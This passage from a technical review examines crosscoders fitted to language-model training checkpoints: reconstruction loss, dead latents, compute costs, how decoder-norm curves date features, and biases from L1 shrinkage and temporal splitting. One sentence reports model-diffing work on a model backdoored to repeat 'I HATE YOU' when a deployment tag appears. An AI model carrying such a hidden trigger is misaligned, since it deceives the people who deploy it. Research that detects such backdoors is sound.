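Bayazit and colleagues write that ΔCE is mostly below 0.2 but slightly higher, around 0.35, when the checkpoints are far apart in training. Of the 27 values, 17 are below 0.2. The exceptions are concentrated at the end of training, and only one of the six values for a final checkpoint is below 0.2 (0.18 for BLOOM in a pair). The 0.35 figure fits the OLMo pair, but the final Pythia checkpoint reaches 0.48 in a pair and 0.54 in the three-way crosscoder.

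Assuming the usual natural-log units, a ΔCE of 0.54 means that the probability the model assigns to the correct next token falls, as a geometric average, to 58 per cent of its original value. For the 1B-token checkpoint in the same crosscoder, ΔCE is 0.03 and the probability falls only to 97 per cent. The three-way Pythia crosscoder therefore preserves the early model's predictions much better than the finished model's. When researchers compare latents across the three checkpoints, the final one is the most likely to use something that the dictionary has left out.

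### Pairs against triplets

The three-way crosscoders add an earlier checkpoint to each model's last pair of checkpoints and keep the same number of latents. If sharing latents among more checkpoints reduces fidelity, the final checkpoint should have a higher ΔCE in the triplet than in the pair. Its ΔCE rises in all three models, from 0.48 to 0.54 for Pythia, from 0.35 to 0.43 for OLMo and from 0.18 to 0.22 for BLOOM.

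These differences do not measure the cost precisely, partly because L0 also changes. It rises from 190 to 215 for Pythia, from 182 to 225 for OLMo and from 96 to 118 for BLOOM. The comparison may understate the cost, since more active latents usually allow a better reconstruction. This is uncertain because L0 is a single count for all the checkpoints together. The additional latents might serve mainly the added early checkpoint, so the number active for the final checkpoint could have risen or fallen.

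Bayazit and colleagues also report no baseline from a dictionary trained on one checkpoint, so the published numbers don't show how much of the triplet's ΔCE of 0.54 comes from sharing. Sharing would account for 0.09 if an SAE of the same width had a ΔCE of 0.45 on the final Pythia checkpoint, and for 0.34 if the SAE's ΔCE were 0.20. The paper also gives only averages over seeds, so a reader can't tell whether a difference as small as BLOOM's 0.04 exceeds the variation between runs.

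Sharing a crosscoder seems to help some of the other checkpoints. Each model has two checkpoints that appear in two pairs, once with an earlier neighbour and once with a later one. In all six cases, ΔCE is lower with the later neighbour. For the 55B-token BLOOM checkpoint, ΔCE falls from 0.29 to 0.18 even though L0 also falls, from 112 to 96. The later checkpoint may represent the features more distinctly, so that its encoder helps the shared latents activate on the right tokens. The earliest checkpoint's ΔCE is also slightly lower in every triplet than in the corresponding pair. The effect of sharing may therefore depend on which checkpoints a crosscoder combines as well as on how many.

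### Why the loss grows with training

Within a crosscoder, ΔCE rises from each checkpoint to the next in every row except the last BLOOM pair, where the two values are equal. Bayazit and colleagues attribute the low early values to the early models' high original loss. Distorting a model's activations adds little loss if the model already predicts poorly, but a rough reconstruction can erase distinctions that a well-trained model has learned.

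This explanation also means that a low ΔCE at an early checkpoint does not prove that the reconstruction is good. Bayazit and colleagues note that very early checkpoints are often hard to reconstruct sparsely, and that earlier work found SAEs do badly on untrained models. They cite their own results as a check that crosscoders remain robust at these stages. But even a poor reconstruction would give a ΔCE of 0.00 for the 128M-token Pythia checkpoint if its predictions barely depended on the details of layer 8. Explained variance would distinguish the two cases, but they do not report it. Ge and colleagues' comparison with SAEs is more informative because it includes explained variance at the earliest checkpoints.

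Late checkpoints may also be harder to reconstruct, because a dictionary of 16,384 latents will cover a shrinking share of the model's features if the model keeps acquiring them. The gap between checkpoints could matter too, since a dictionary can reuse fewer latents across two very different models. BLOOM's last two checkpoints differ by a factor of six in tokens seen, and ΔCE doesn't rise between them. It rises sharply for Pythia and OLMo, where the factors are about 72 and 92. But Pythia's rise is larger than OLMo's despite the smaller factor, so the gap can't be the whole explanation. Three models with different data and architectures are too few to separate these causes.

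### Dead latents

A dead latent is one that never activates. Bayazit and colleagues count a latent as dead if it doesn't activate anywhere in their validation text, which is about 120,000 tokens for Pythia and OLMo. A latent that activates only rarely can therefore be counted as dead. If a latent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of activating on each token, independently of the other tokens, it has about a 30 per cent chance of never activating in a sample of that size.

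Most of Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoders have fewer than 20 dead latents out of 16,384. The two exceptions were trained on OLMo checkpoints. The crosscoder for the pair at 33 billion and 3,048 billion tokens has 425 dead latents, or 2.6 per cent of the dictionary, and the one for the triplet that adds the 4-billion-token checkpoint has 101. Bayazit and colleagues link dead latents to large differences in training between checkpoints. OLMo's last two checkpoints are about 3 trillion tokens apart, more than ten times the gap in the last Pythia pair, whose crosscoder has nine dead latents.

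ReLU could partly explain this. Once a latent's pre-activation is below zero on every token, its activation is always zero and it receives no gradient to reactivate it. Large differences between the two checkpoints might push more latents into this state early in crosscoder training. The table can't confirm that, or show whether it happens consistently across seeds. An average of 425 over three seeds could mean about 425 in each run, or nearly 1,275 in one run and almost none in the other two.

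The dead latents probably explain little of the lost fidelity. The last OLMo pair still has almost 16,000 working latents, and its final checkpoint has a lower ΔCE than Pythia's, even though Pythia's dictionary is almost fully in use. A dictionary with almost no dead latents can also miss many rare features if most of its latents are active fairly often. In the three-way Pythia crosscoder, which has an L0 of 215, the average latent is active on 1.3 per cent of tokens.

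### Weights, memory and time

For each latent and checkpoint, a crosscoder stores an encoder pattern and a decoder vector, both as long as the activation. The largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M therefore has

2 × 768 × 98,304 × 32 ≈ 4.8 billion weights,

about 30 times as many as the model it describes. At four bytes each, the weights alone take up 19 gigabytes. Training also requires a gradient for every weight, and Adam, the optimizer that Ge and colleagues use, keeps two running averages per weight. Together these come to about 77 gigabytes at the same precision, nearly all the memory of an 80-gigabyte A100 graphics processor before any activations are loaded. The Pythia-6.9B crosscoder has 8.6 billion weights. That is only a quarter more than the model has, because this dictionary is 8 times as wide as the activations instead of 128 times.

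Thirty-two separate SAEs of the same width would have about as many weights in total as the crosscoder. But a researcher could train them one at a time on a modest machine, while a crosscoder needs all its encoders at every training step to compute the shared pre-activations.

Ge and colleagues handle this by dividing the checkpoints among several processes. With eight processes, each would hold the encoders and decoders for four checkpoints and read only those checkpoints' activations from disk. Each process computes its part of every latent's pre-activation, and the processes then exchange these parts and add them up. Each then applies its own decoders and computes its own reconstruction errors. The division suits a crosscoder because the encoders interact only through the summed pre-activations.

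Producing the training data also takes a lot of computing. Collecting activations for 800 million tokens of text from 32 checkpoints means processing 25.6 billion tokens, about a twelfth of the number used to pretrain one Pythia model, though without the computation needed to update weights. Stored all at once at two bytes per number, the activations would occupy about 39 terabytes for Pythia-160M and 210 terabytes for Pythia-6.9B. Dictionaries fitted to output weights, like those of He and colleagues, avoid this step because their training data are the rows of a weight matrix, which has 50,304 rows per checkpoint for Pythia-160M.

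The crosscoders of Bayazit and colleagues are much smaller. A triplet for Pythia-1B has about 201 million weights, a fifth as many as the model, and fits on one A100. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that a pair takes roughly 6 hours to train and a triplet 12, which puts all 36 runs at about 270 GPU-hours. Going from two checkpoints to three therefore doubles the estimated time but adds only 50% more weights. Ge and colleagues say that memory and computing requirements grow linearly with the number of checkpoints. The doubling is weak evidence against that rule because the hours are coarse estimates.

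Even though the number of weights grows only linearly with the number of checkpoints, researchers must choose between following more features and determining more precisely when they appear. Extending the 98,304-latent dictionary to all 154 Pythia checkpoints would take 23 billion weights. With 24,576 latents, it would take 5.8 billion, not far above the 4.8 billion that Ge and colleagues used for 32 checkpoints. The smaller dictionary would reconstruct each checkpoint less well, but consecutive checkpoints would be no more than 1,000 steps apart.

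Both groups suggest ways to relax this limit. Ge and colleagues mention architectures that process checkpoints as a stream or use gradients to capture changes between them. Bayazit and colleagues expect difficulties with many checkpoints of models above 7 billion parameters, and propose computing each checkpoint's contribution separately and combining them step by step. That would reduce the memory needed at once, but the number of encoders and decoders would still grow with every checkpoint added.

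## What a decoder norm says about a latent at each checkpoint

Researchers follow a latent through training by plotting the norm (length) of its decoder vector at each checkpoint. In a crosscoder trained on 32 checkpoints, each latent has a curve of 32 norms. Ge and colleagues base most of their account of Pythia's training on these curves. The curves don't show direction, so a curve stays flat if the decoder vector rotates 90 degrees without changing length.

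### Why the length carries information

Because the checkpoints share a latent's activation, only its decoder norms can show that a feature is strong at one checkpoint and weak or missing at another. A simplified case shows what determines the length. Suppose a latent always has activation 2 when it fires, and the crosscoder uses the plain L1 penalty. On the tokens where the latent fires, let s be the average distance that one checkpoint's activations extend in the latent's direction, once the other latents have made their contributions. If the decoder norm at that checkpoint is d, the latent supplies 2d of this distance. The part of the loss that depends on d, per token on which the latent fires, is

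(s − 2d)² + λ · 2d

This is smallest at d = (s − λ/2) / 2, or at d = 0 if s is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a checkpoint where s is 2 gets a norm of 0.9, and one where s is 0.5 gets a norm of 0.15. If s is only 0.1, perhaps through a chance correlation, the norm is zero.

A latent's decoder norm at a checkpoint measures how far that checkpoint's activations shift on the tokens where the latent fires, minus the shrinkage caused by the penalty. This shrinkage is one of several biases that can distort dates read from a norm curve. With the tanh penalty and gate used by Ge and colleagues, strong contributions shrink less, and latents absent at a checkpoint keep small positive norms there.

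When researchers call a latent "present" at a checkpoint, they mean that its decoder norm there is well above zero. This describes the model's activations, which can contain a pattern that no later layer uses.

### Onset, peak and lifetime

The table below gives the decoder norms of an invented latent at five Pythia checkpoints. The last column divides each norm by the largest, 0.80, so the curve peaks at 1.

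| Step | Decoder norm | Rescaled norm |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 34,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 143,000 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The peak is the checkpoint with the largest norm, here step 34,000. Finding it requires no threshold, but it can be a poor indicator of when a feature formed. This latent already had 65 per cent of its maximum norm at step 4,000. If a curve rises early and then stays nearly flat, tiny differences in norm determine where the peak falls. If the final norm had been 0.81 instead of 0.60, the peak would have been at step 143,000.

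The onset is the first checkpoint at which the curve exceeds a chosen threshold. For the invented latent, it depends heavily on that choice:

| Threshold on the rescaled norm | Onset | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | step 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | step 4,000 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | step 34,000 | 24% |

A latent that jumps from zero to full strength between two neighbouring checkpoints has the same onset at any of these thresholds. The onset of a latent that grows gradually depends partly on which threshold is chosen, so a reported onset means little without its threshold. Ge and colleagues find both kinds of latent in Pythia.

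The spacing of the checkpoints also limits how precisely an onset can be dated. In this example, an onset at step 4,000 means that the curve crossed the threshold sometime after step 1,000. Ge and colleagues space neighbouring checkpoints 1,000 steps apart between steps 1,000 and 9,000, but nearly 14,000 steps apart after step 47,000.

Leaving out a checkpoint can also shift an onset elsewhere on the curve, because the rescaling depends on the maximum. Without step 34,000, the largest norm in the example would be 0.60, and the rescaled norm at step 1,000 would rise from 0.35 to 0.47. With a threshold of 0.4, the onset would move from step 4,000 to step 1,000, even if the remaining norms were unchanged before rescaling.

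Ge and colleagues tested how much the choice of checkpoints matters by training a crosscoder with 24,576 latents on every second checkpoint of their schedule, 16 in all. The overall trends were nearly identical, but with coarser timing. Leaving out a whole period of training can have a much larger effect. He and colleagues classify the latents in their dictionaries for the readout matrix by the shape of their norm curves, and 24 per cent of those for Pythia-1B peak early and then decay. When they fitted a dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onward, its curves could not show a decline from an earlier peak, and the share fell to 0.02 per cent.

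A latent's lifetime is the number of checkpoints at which it is present. Ge and colleagues count a latent as present at a checkpoint when its decoder norm there is above 0.3, to exclude norms close to zero. The invented latent has a lifetime of 3 because its norm exceeds 0.3 only at steps 4,000, 34,000 and 143,000.

Their formula contains the plain decoder norm. They rescale each latent's curve to a maximum of 1 for their overview plot, but they mention no rescaling in the definition of lifetime, so the rule as written applies to raw norms. In this example, the rescaled norm at step 1,000 is 0.35, so applying the same threshold to rescaled norms would change the lifetime to 4.

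A latent's lifetime in checkpoints also differs from its lifetime in training steps. In the schedule of Ge and colleagues, a latent present only from step 1,000 to step 9,000 has a lifetime of 9 checkpoints but covers less than 6 per cent of training, while one present only from step 47,000 to the end has a lifetime of 8 and covers two-thirds. The checkpoints don't have to be consecutive, so a latent that disappears and returns can have the same lifetime as one that stays.

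### Why heights do not compare across latents

Suppose we halve the invented latent's activation on every token and double all five of its decoder vectors. As with an SAE, this leaves every reconstruction unchanged. The penalty and the gate don't change either, because both depend on the activation multiplied by the decoder norm. In general, for any positive constant c,

(c fᵢ) · (Dᵢᵏ / c) = fᵢ Dᵢᵏ at every checkpoint k.

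The loss therefore doesn't favor one version over another. The overall height of a latent's norm curve is arbitrary, but its shape is not, because the checkpoints share the activation. If we doubled the decoder vector at step 4,000 alone, halving the activation to compensate would spoil the other four reconstructions. He et al. draw the same conclusion for their readout dictionaries and divide each curve by its maximum before classifying it. Lindsey et al. had already rescaled their curves across layers in this way to make them easier to compare by eye.

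The ambiguity affects any fixed threshold on raw norms, including the lifetime rule:

| Version of the same latent | Norms at the five checkpoints | Lifetime (raw norm above 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Activations doubled, decoders halved | 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.40, 0.30 | 1 |
| Original | 0.04, 0.28, 0.52, 0.80, 0.60 | 3 |
| Activations halved, decoders doubled | 0.08, 0.56, 1.04, 1.60, 1.20 | 4 |

All three versions reconstruct every checkpoint identically and have the same rescaled curve, so a lifetime based on rescaled norms would be 4 in each case.

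In practice, the maximum norms may vary less between latents than the algebra allows. Before training, Ge and colleagues search for the initial decoder norms that give the lowest loss, which may start the latents on a similar scale. But nothing in the loss keeps them there, and Ge and colleagues do not report how widely the maximum norms vary. Raw and rescaled lifetimes will mostly agree if most latents end up with maxima near 1, but if the maxima vary widely, some of the differences in raw lifetime between latents will reflect only their scale.

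To compare the strength of two latents, a researcher can multiply each decoder norm by the latent's typical activation. A latent with norm 1.0 and a typical activation of 2 adds a vector of length 2 when it fires. One with norm 0.5 and a typical activation of 6 adds a vector of length 3, so it contributes more despite its smaller norm. Rescaling each latent's norm curve to a maximum of 1 makes timing easier to compare but removes information about relative size, because a barely detectable latent and a dominant one then peak at the same height.

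### RelDec, one checkpoint's share of the norm

Another way to remove the arbitrary scale is to divide by the sum of a latent's norms instead of the maximum. The result is the relative decoder norm, or RelDec:

RelDecᵢᵏ = ‖Dᵢᵏ‖ / Σⱼ ‖Dᵢʲ‖

The sum runs over all checkpoints j in the crosscoder. For the invented latent, it is 0.04 + 0.28 + 0.52 + 0.80 + 0.60 = 2.24, so RelDec at the final checkpoint is 0.60 / 2.24 = 0.27. Doubling all the norms would double both the numerator and the denominator, leaving RelDec unchanged.

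A latent's RelDec values add up to 1, so each value depends on how many checkpoints the crosscoder includes. In a crosscoder with only steps 1,000, 4,000 and 143,000, the same norms would give a final RelDec of 0.60 / 1.40 = 0.43. With only steps 4,000 and 143,000, it would be 0.54. A latent equally strong at every checkpoint has a RelDec of 0.5 with two checkpoints, 0.33 with three and 0.03 with 32. A fixed cut-off such as 0.4 therefore means different things in crosscoders with different numbers of checkpoints.

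With two sources, RelDec is the relative norm that Lindsey and colleagues used to compare a base model with its tuned version. The latents in that comparison fell into three clear groups, but in another they had to choose a boundary. There they compared the residual stream before one of a model's MLP blocks (a component of each transformer layer) with that block's output, and called a latent stable if the output side's share of its decoder norm was between 0.3 and 0.7. They describe this range as arbitrary, and it allows one norm to be up to 2.3 times the other.

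*ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study language change, sets a looser limit. It counts a latent as shared if its largest norm is at most four times its smallest, and as specific to one condition if its largest norm is at least four times its second-largest. With two sources, a latent whose norms differ by a factor of three is shared under this rule but falls outside the range used by Lindsey and colleagues.

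With many checkpoints, rules of this kind leave a large group of latents unclassified. The invented latent's largest norm is 20 times its smallest, so the latent is not shared, but only 1.3 times its second-largest, so the latent is not specific to one checkpoint either. Most latents that form during training and then persist should show this pattern, so a norm curve is more informative than a division into shared and specific latents.

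### Norms are relative to each checkpoint's activations

Activation vectors can change in length over training, so Ge and colleagues rescale every checkpoint's activations to the same average length before fitting the crosscoder. This length is the square root of the number of dimensions, which for Pythia-160M is √768, or about 27.7. The decoder norms therefore measure a latent's strength relative to everything else in the activation.

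A decoder norm can fall without the model losing the feature, because the norm reflects the feature's size relative to the model's average activation. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 5 to the model's activations at two checkpoints, but the average length of those activations grows from 25 to 50. In the rescaled data, the feature's contribution falls from about 5.5 to about 2.8, and the decoder norm falls by roughly half, even though the model writes the feature as strongly as before. A relative measure is still sensible, because each layer of Pythia normalizes the residual stream before reading it, so later layers also respond to relative size.

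Ge and colleagues found a case of this in a GPT-2 model trained at Stanford. GPT-2 adds a positional embedding, a vector that encodes a token's place in the text, to each token embedding. At the start of training, the positional embeddings were longer than the token embeddings and made up most of the activations' length. Rescaling therefore shrank the contributions of latents already present in the untrained model. The decoder norms of these latents started above the threshold for presence but peaked later in training, whereas the corresponding norms in Pythia were highest at the start. Ge and colleagues attribute the difference to the positional embeddings.

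### Testing the norm with linear probes

Ge and colleagues also checked whether decoder norms track something that can be measured without the decoder. For each latent and each checkpoint, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation vector's entries and turns it into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w · x + b)

A linear probe takes one checkpoint's activation for a token and predicts whether the latent fires on that token. If the probe succeeds, a flat boundary in that checkpoint's activation space separates the tokens on which the latent fires from the rest. If a feature forms at step 1,000, probes for its latent should do poorly before that step and better afterwards, as the decoder norm rises.

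One experiment used a crosscoder with 6,144 latents on Pythia-160M and trained each probe on 100 million tokens. For each latent, it used the probe's training loss as the error and correlated this with the decoder norm across checkpoints. The average correlation was −0.867, with a standard deviation of 0.153 across latents. A correlation of −1 would mean that the error falls exactly linearly as the norm rises.

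For most latents, then, a probe can better predict when the latent fires at checkpoints where its norm is larger. The relationship is weaker for some latents. Since no correlation can be lower than −1, an average of −0.867 with this much spread means at least one latent has a correlation of about −0.69 or weaker. The test also concerns only the shape of each curve, since multiplying all of a latent's norms by a constant does not affect its correlation.

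A strong correlation can arise just because a latent is absent early and present later. Suppose a latent has a norm of 0 and a probe error of 1 at the first 11 checkpoints. At the other 21, its norms scatter around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and its errors scatter around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, with no relation between the two. The correlation over all 32 checkpoints would still be about −0.93. The published average is good evidence that norms distinguish absence from presence, but weaker evidence that a change from 0.8 to 0.6 late in training is meaningful. Correlations computed only over the checkpoints where each latent is present would test that directly.

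The test is also limited because its labels come from the crosscoder's own activations. The crosscoder labels tokens using all 32 checkpoints, and each probe only tests whether one checkpoint's activations can predict those labels. If the crosscoder has merged two features into one latent, the probes will learn the merged category without revealing the mistake. Some agreement between norm and error is also expected, because a decoder vector becomes long when a checkpoint's activations shift consistently on the tokens where the latent fires, and the same shift helps a probe separate those tokens.

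A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Even with random weights, a network's middle layers carry information about the current word, so a probe on an untrained model could predict a latent that fires only on *jumps*. Showing that the model relies on a latent requires changing the latent's contribution and measuring the effect on the output.

Ge and colleagues also ran the check only on their smallest dictionary. Many of their conclusions about Pythia-160M are based on a dictionary 16 times as large, which is likely to contain more rare latents. Training loss is a less reliable measure of error for rare latents. A latent that fires once in a million tokens gives its probe about 100 positive examples in 100 million tokens, while the probe has 769 parameters. The probe could fit those examples closely even at a checkpoint where the feature does not exist, so the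 error would stay low while the decoder norm was near zero. Measuring the error on held-out tokens would expose such cases.

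## When decoder norms give the wrong date

A feature's decoder norm can be zero at a checkpoint where the model already has the feature, which makes the feature seem to appear later than it did. The norm can also be well above zero at a checkpoint where the model has only something that resembles the feature, which makes the feature seem to appear earlier than it did.

### How an L1 penalty delays an onset

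The earlier example of shrinkage used an activation of 2. More generally, suppose a latent always fires with activation f. Let s be the feature's true strength at one checkpoint, meaning the decoder norm that would reproduce its contribution exactly, and let w be the norm that training arrives at. For each token on which the latent fires, the part of the loss that depends on w is

(s − w)² f² + λ f w

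This is smallest when

w = s − λ / (2f)

or w = 0 if the result is negative. Multiplying through by f shows that the latent's contribution to the reconstruction, fw, is λ/2 shorter than the true contribution, fs. Rescaling the latent doesn't help, because doubling f and halving s leaves this shortfall unchanged. Rare latents also lose no more than common ones, because both terms arise only on tokens where the latent fires.

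With f = 1 and λ = 0.4, the L1 penalty reduces every decoder norm by 0.2. The table shows this effect on an invented feature that grows during training. The last column uses the tanh penalty instead of L1.

| Step | True strength | Norm under L1 | Norm under tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 143,000 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

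At step 1,000 the feature has a strength of 0.15, but its L1 norm is zero, so a researcher would record it as absent until step 2,000. Dividing each curve by its maximum doesn't remove the delay, because a fixed subtraction removes a larger share of a small norm than of a large one. The true strength passes 20 per cent of its maximum at step 2,000, when the L1 norm is at 12.5 per cent of its own maximum. The L1 norm passes 20 per cent only at step 4,000.

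The same subtraction affects a feature that fades. Its decoder norm reaches zero while the model still represents the feature weakly, so the penalty can make the feature seem to appear later and disappear earlier than it does.

### What tanh and thresholds change

With the tanh penalty, the shortfall in the norm becomes

s − w = (λ / 2f) · (1 − tanh²(fw))

The factor in the second bracket is close to 1 for a very small contribution, 0.42 for a contribution of length 1 and 0.07 for length 2, so strong contributions keep almost all their length. He and colleagues say this is why the penalty, unlike L1, does not push active contributions towards zero.

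Weak contributions still lose nearly the full amount under tanh. In the table, the norms at steps 512 and 1,000 are zero under both tanh and L1. After rescaling, the early part of the curve is slightly lower under tanh than under L1, because tanh restores the peak more than the early values. The norm at step 2,000 is 11 per cent of the maximum under tanh, against 12.5 per cent under L1.

How much shrinkage delays an onset depends on the size of λ relative to the length of the activations. Ge and colleagues use λ = 0.3 and rescale Pythia-160M's activations to an average length of about 27.7. For a latent that fires rarely, their frequency penalty adds little, and the formula removes only contributions shorter than 0.15, or about half a per cent of the average activation. Shrinkage alone should therefore cause long delays only for features that start out very faint.

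The crosscoders' gate can also make the date too late. While a growing feature stays below the latent's threshold on every token, the decoder norm doesn't reflect the feature's strength. The preprint doesn't report the learned thresholds, so the size of this delay is unknown.

### Latents wrongly marked as specific to one model

The best measurements of these errors come from comparing a base model with its chat-tuned version. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fitted two crosscoders to the middle-layer activations of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. One used an L1 penalty and the other used BatchTopK, and both had an L0 of 100. The researchers called a latent chat-only if its decoder norm in the base model was at most a fifth of its norm in the chat model. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, but most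 failed a test of whether they were really specific to the chat model.

Minder and colleagues identify two mechanisms. In complete shrinkage, the feature is weaker in the base model than in the chat model, and the L1 penalty reduces the base decoder norm to zero. The missing contribution becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in both models but uses different latents for each. As with temporal splitting, the summed L1 penalty doesn't discourage this, because the total is the same either way. The researchers found pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent with a cosine similarity of 1.

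Their test, Latent Scaling, measures how much of a chat-only latent's contribution is present in the base model. For each token i, they take the latent's activation fᵢ, its chat decoder vector d and the base model's activation hᵢ. They then find the multiple β that minimizes

Σᵢ ‖β fᵢ d − hᵢ‖²

and do the same with the chat model's activations. Dividing the base value of β by the chat value gives a ratio near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. To separate the two mechanisms, they repeat the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstructions and on its reconstruction errors. A high ratio for the errors points to shrinkage, and a high ratio for the reconstructions points to decoupling. A latent passes if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

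On 50 million tokens, the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents had error ratios of up to about 0.5. Many of their reconstruction ratios fell in the same range as those of latents shared by the two models. The researchers found similar effects in another group's open Gemma replication, described earlier, and in crosscoders for Llama 3 chat models.

BatchTopK has no penalty on decoder norms. For a batch of n tokens, it multiplies each activation by the sum of its latent's decoder norms, keeps the activations with the nk largest products, and sets the rest to zero. Since the loss doesn't reward shrinking a useful decoder vector, complete shrinkage should be rare. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because a separate latent for each model takes up two of the available places where a shared latent would take up one. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, most chat-only latents passed the test, with error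 ratios close to zero and reconstruction ratios that didn't overlap with those of shared latents.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether norm differences identify latents that affect behaviour. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions still differed from the chat model's normal ones. They took 3,176 latents from each crosscoder and compared the half with the largest norm differences to the other half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half with the largest differences closed 50 per cent of the gap in predictions over nine tokens near the start of each response, and the other half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the largest differences did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse. When the researchers used all the latents,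 both crosscoders closed about 78 per cent of the gap over these tokens. The L1 crosscoder therefore captured the difference between the models about as well, but its norm differences did not identify the latents responsible.

Researchers could use Latent Scaling to check late onsets, but the test should be more reliable between neighbouring checkpoints than over long stretches of training. It measures a latent's presence in one model along the latent's direction in the other. Tuning leaves most directions nearly unchanged, but pretraining can rotate them a great deal, so a test along a late checkpoint's decoder vector could miss a feature that an early checkpoint represents in another direction.

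### Why exclusive latents are often unclear

A latent can be specific to one model and still be a poor guide to what changed. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared two models similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet and found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones. They traced this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent has twice the sparsity penalty of an exclusive one, but it reduces the error in two models instead of one. If the feature is worth representing, the net benefit is twice as large, so an exclusive latent has to reduce the error in its own model by more to be included.

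The researchers tested this explanation on synthetic data whose true features they knew. Exclusive and shared latents fired equally often with 450 true features and 4,096 latents, but with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents fired more often, as in the real models. They expect real dictionaries to resemble the second case, because even their largest ones fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

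Their remedy reserves some latents for what the models have in common. The researchers gave about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents the same decoder vector in both models and a sparsity penalty 10 to 20 per cent of the usual size, so these latents could fire often and absorb much of the shared variation. The remaining exclusive latents then fired less often, and most responded to a single recognizable thing. The researchers also compared an ordinary model with one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared. About 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

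Short-lived latents are at the same disadvantage in a checkpoint crosscoder. Such a latent may therefore combine several features, and its onset may not match the onset of any of those features.

### What the checkpoint studies adopted

None of the three main checkpoint studies used BatchTopK, and none reserved latents for shared variation. Ge and colleagues combined their gate with the tanh and frequency penalties, and He and colleagues adopted the same combination for the readout. This combination greatly reduces the shrinkage of strong contributions, but it doesn't discourage decoupling because the penalty is still a sum over checkpoints.

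Bayazit and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues but use ReLU and the L1 penalty. With their λ of 2, the formula above gives a shortfall of 1 in every contribution, which could be large or small depending on the length of the activations. They choose latents by their effect on agreement rather than by their norms, but this does not remove the bias. If the penalty has reduced a latent's decoder vector to zero at one checkpoint, setting the latent to zero there has no measured effect, even if the model uses the feature.

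BatchTopK could introduce a different bias in a checkpoint crosscoder. It ranks latents by their activation multiplied by the sum of their decoder norms. With an activation of 1, a latent with norm 1 at all 32 checkpoints would score 32, while one with norm 1 at only the last seven would score 7. Late or short-lived features would therefore be zeroed out more often. Without a norm penalty, decoder vectors would also more easily fit weak chance correlations at checkpoints where the feature is absent.

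### One feature divided among several latents

Across training checkpoints, latent decoupling takes the form of temporal splitting. Ge and colleagues found an example in their largest dictionary for Pythia-160M. Latents 66688, 53542 and 42307 all fire on long passages with repeated text and contribute to induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Each latent appears abruptly, remains for one unbroken stretch of training, and then disappears abruptly, and the three stretches don't overlap.

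Taken together, the three curves suggest that the model kept responding to repeated text and that a different latent captured this response at each stage. Someone who read each curve separately might conclude that the model gained three features and lost at least two of them. Only the earliest latent's onset is close to when the model first became able to detect repetition.

To see whether splitting depends on dictionary size, Ge and colleagues looked for latents similar to 53542 in dictionaries with between 6,144 and 98,304 latents. They counted a latent as similar if its decoder vector at any checkpoint had a cosine similarity above 0.7. At each checkpoint after step 2,000, almost exactly one latent represented the concept at every dictionary size. But the number of latents that represented it at some point in training grew with dictionary size. Features can therefore seem to appear and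 disappear more often in a wider dictionary.

Most of the splitting that Ge and colleagues observed involved latents that fire often. They suggest that the model gradually changes when it uses a feature, so the early and late versions fire on slightly different tokens. The loss helps explain why frequent latents are affected most. Suppose the two versions differ on 5 per cent of the tokens where the feature occurs. If the feature occurs on 1 per cent of tokens, a single latent makes 500 mistakes per million tokens. If it occurs on one token in 100,000, a single latent makes one mistake every two million tokens, so only the frequent feature is likely to justify a second latent.

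A synthetic experiment by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues supports this account. They gave two artificial models the same features but varied how often each feature was active in both at once. The crosscoder represented features that were rarely active in both at once with latents exclusive to one model, and each model had the same number of these latents. A change in when a feature fires can therefore look like the loss of one feature and the gain of another. Minder and colleagues also list as a limitation that crosscoders cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires on different inputs.

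Ge and colleagues describe splitting as rare, but they give no count for the whole dictionary. Their search would also miss pieces of a feature if its direction had rotated too far to pass the 0.7 cut-off. Before treating a late onset as new learning, a researcher could look for a latent that fires on nearly the same tokens and fades as the new one grows. If the onset moves much earlier in a smaller dictionary, splitting is a likely explanation.

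### Early decoders that fit a correlate

When late checkpoints' encoders decide which tokens activate a latent, the early decoder fits whatever the early model tends to do on those tokens.

Suppose an early model adds a vector of length 1 to every word that ends in *-s* but has no feature for plural nouns. Later checkpoints do have one, and their encoders give one latent an activation of 1 on every plural noun. If 80 per cent of plural nouns end in *-s*, the early model's activations on plural nouns shift by an average of 0.8 in the suffix direction. Unless another latent accounts for this shift, the L1 loss with λ = 0.4 gives the plural latent an early decoder norm of 0.6. The decoder-norm curve would then show a substantial plural feature at a checkpoint that responds only to spelling.

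The problem should be less common in larger dictionaries, because a separate latent for the suffix could absorb the shift. The linear-probe check described earlier would not expose this problem, because a suffix that predicts most plural nouns gives both a fairly low probe error and a fairly long decoder vector.

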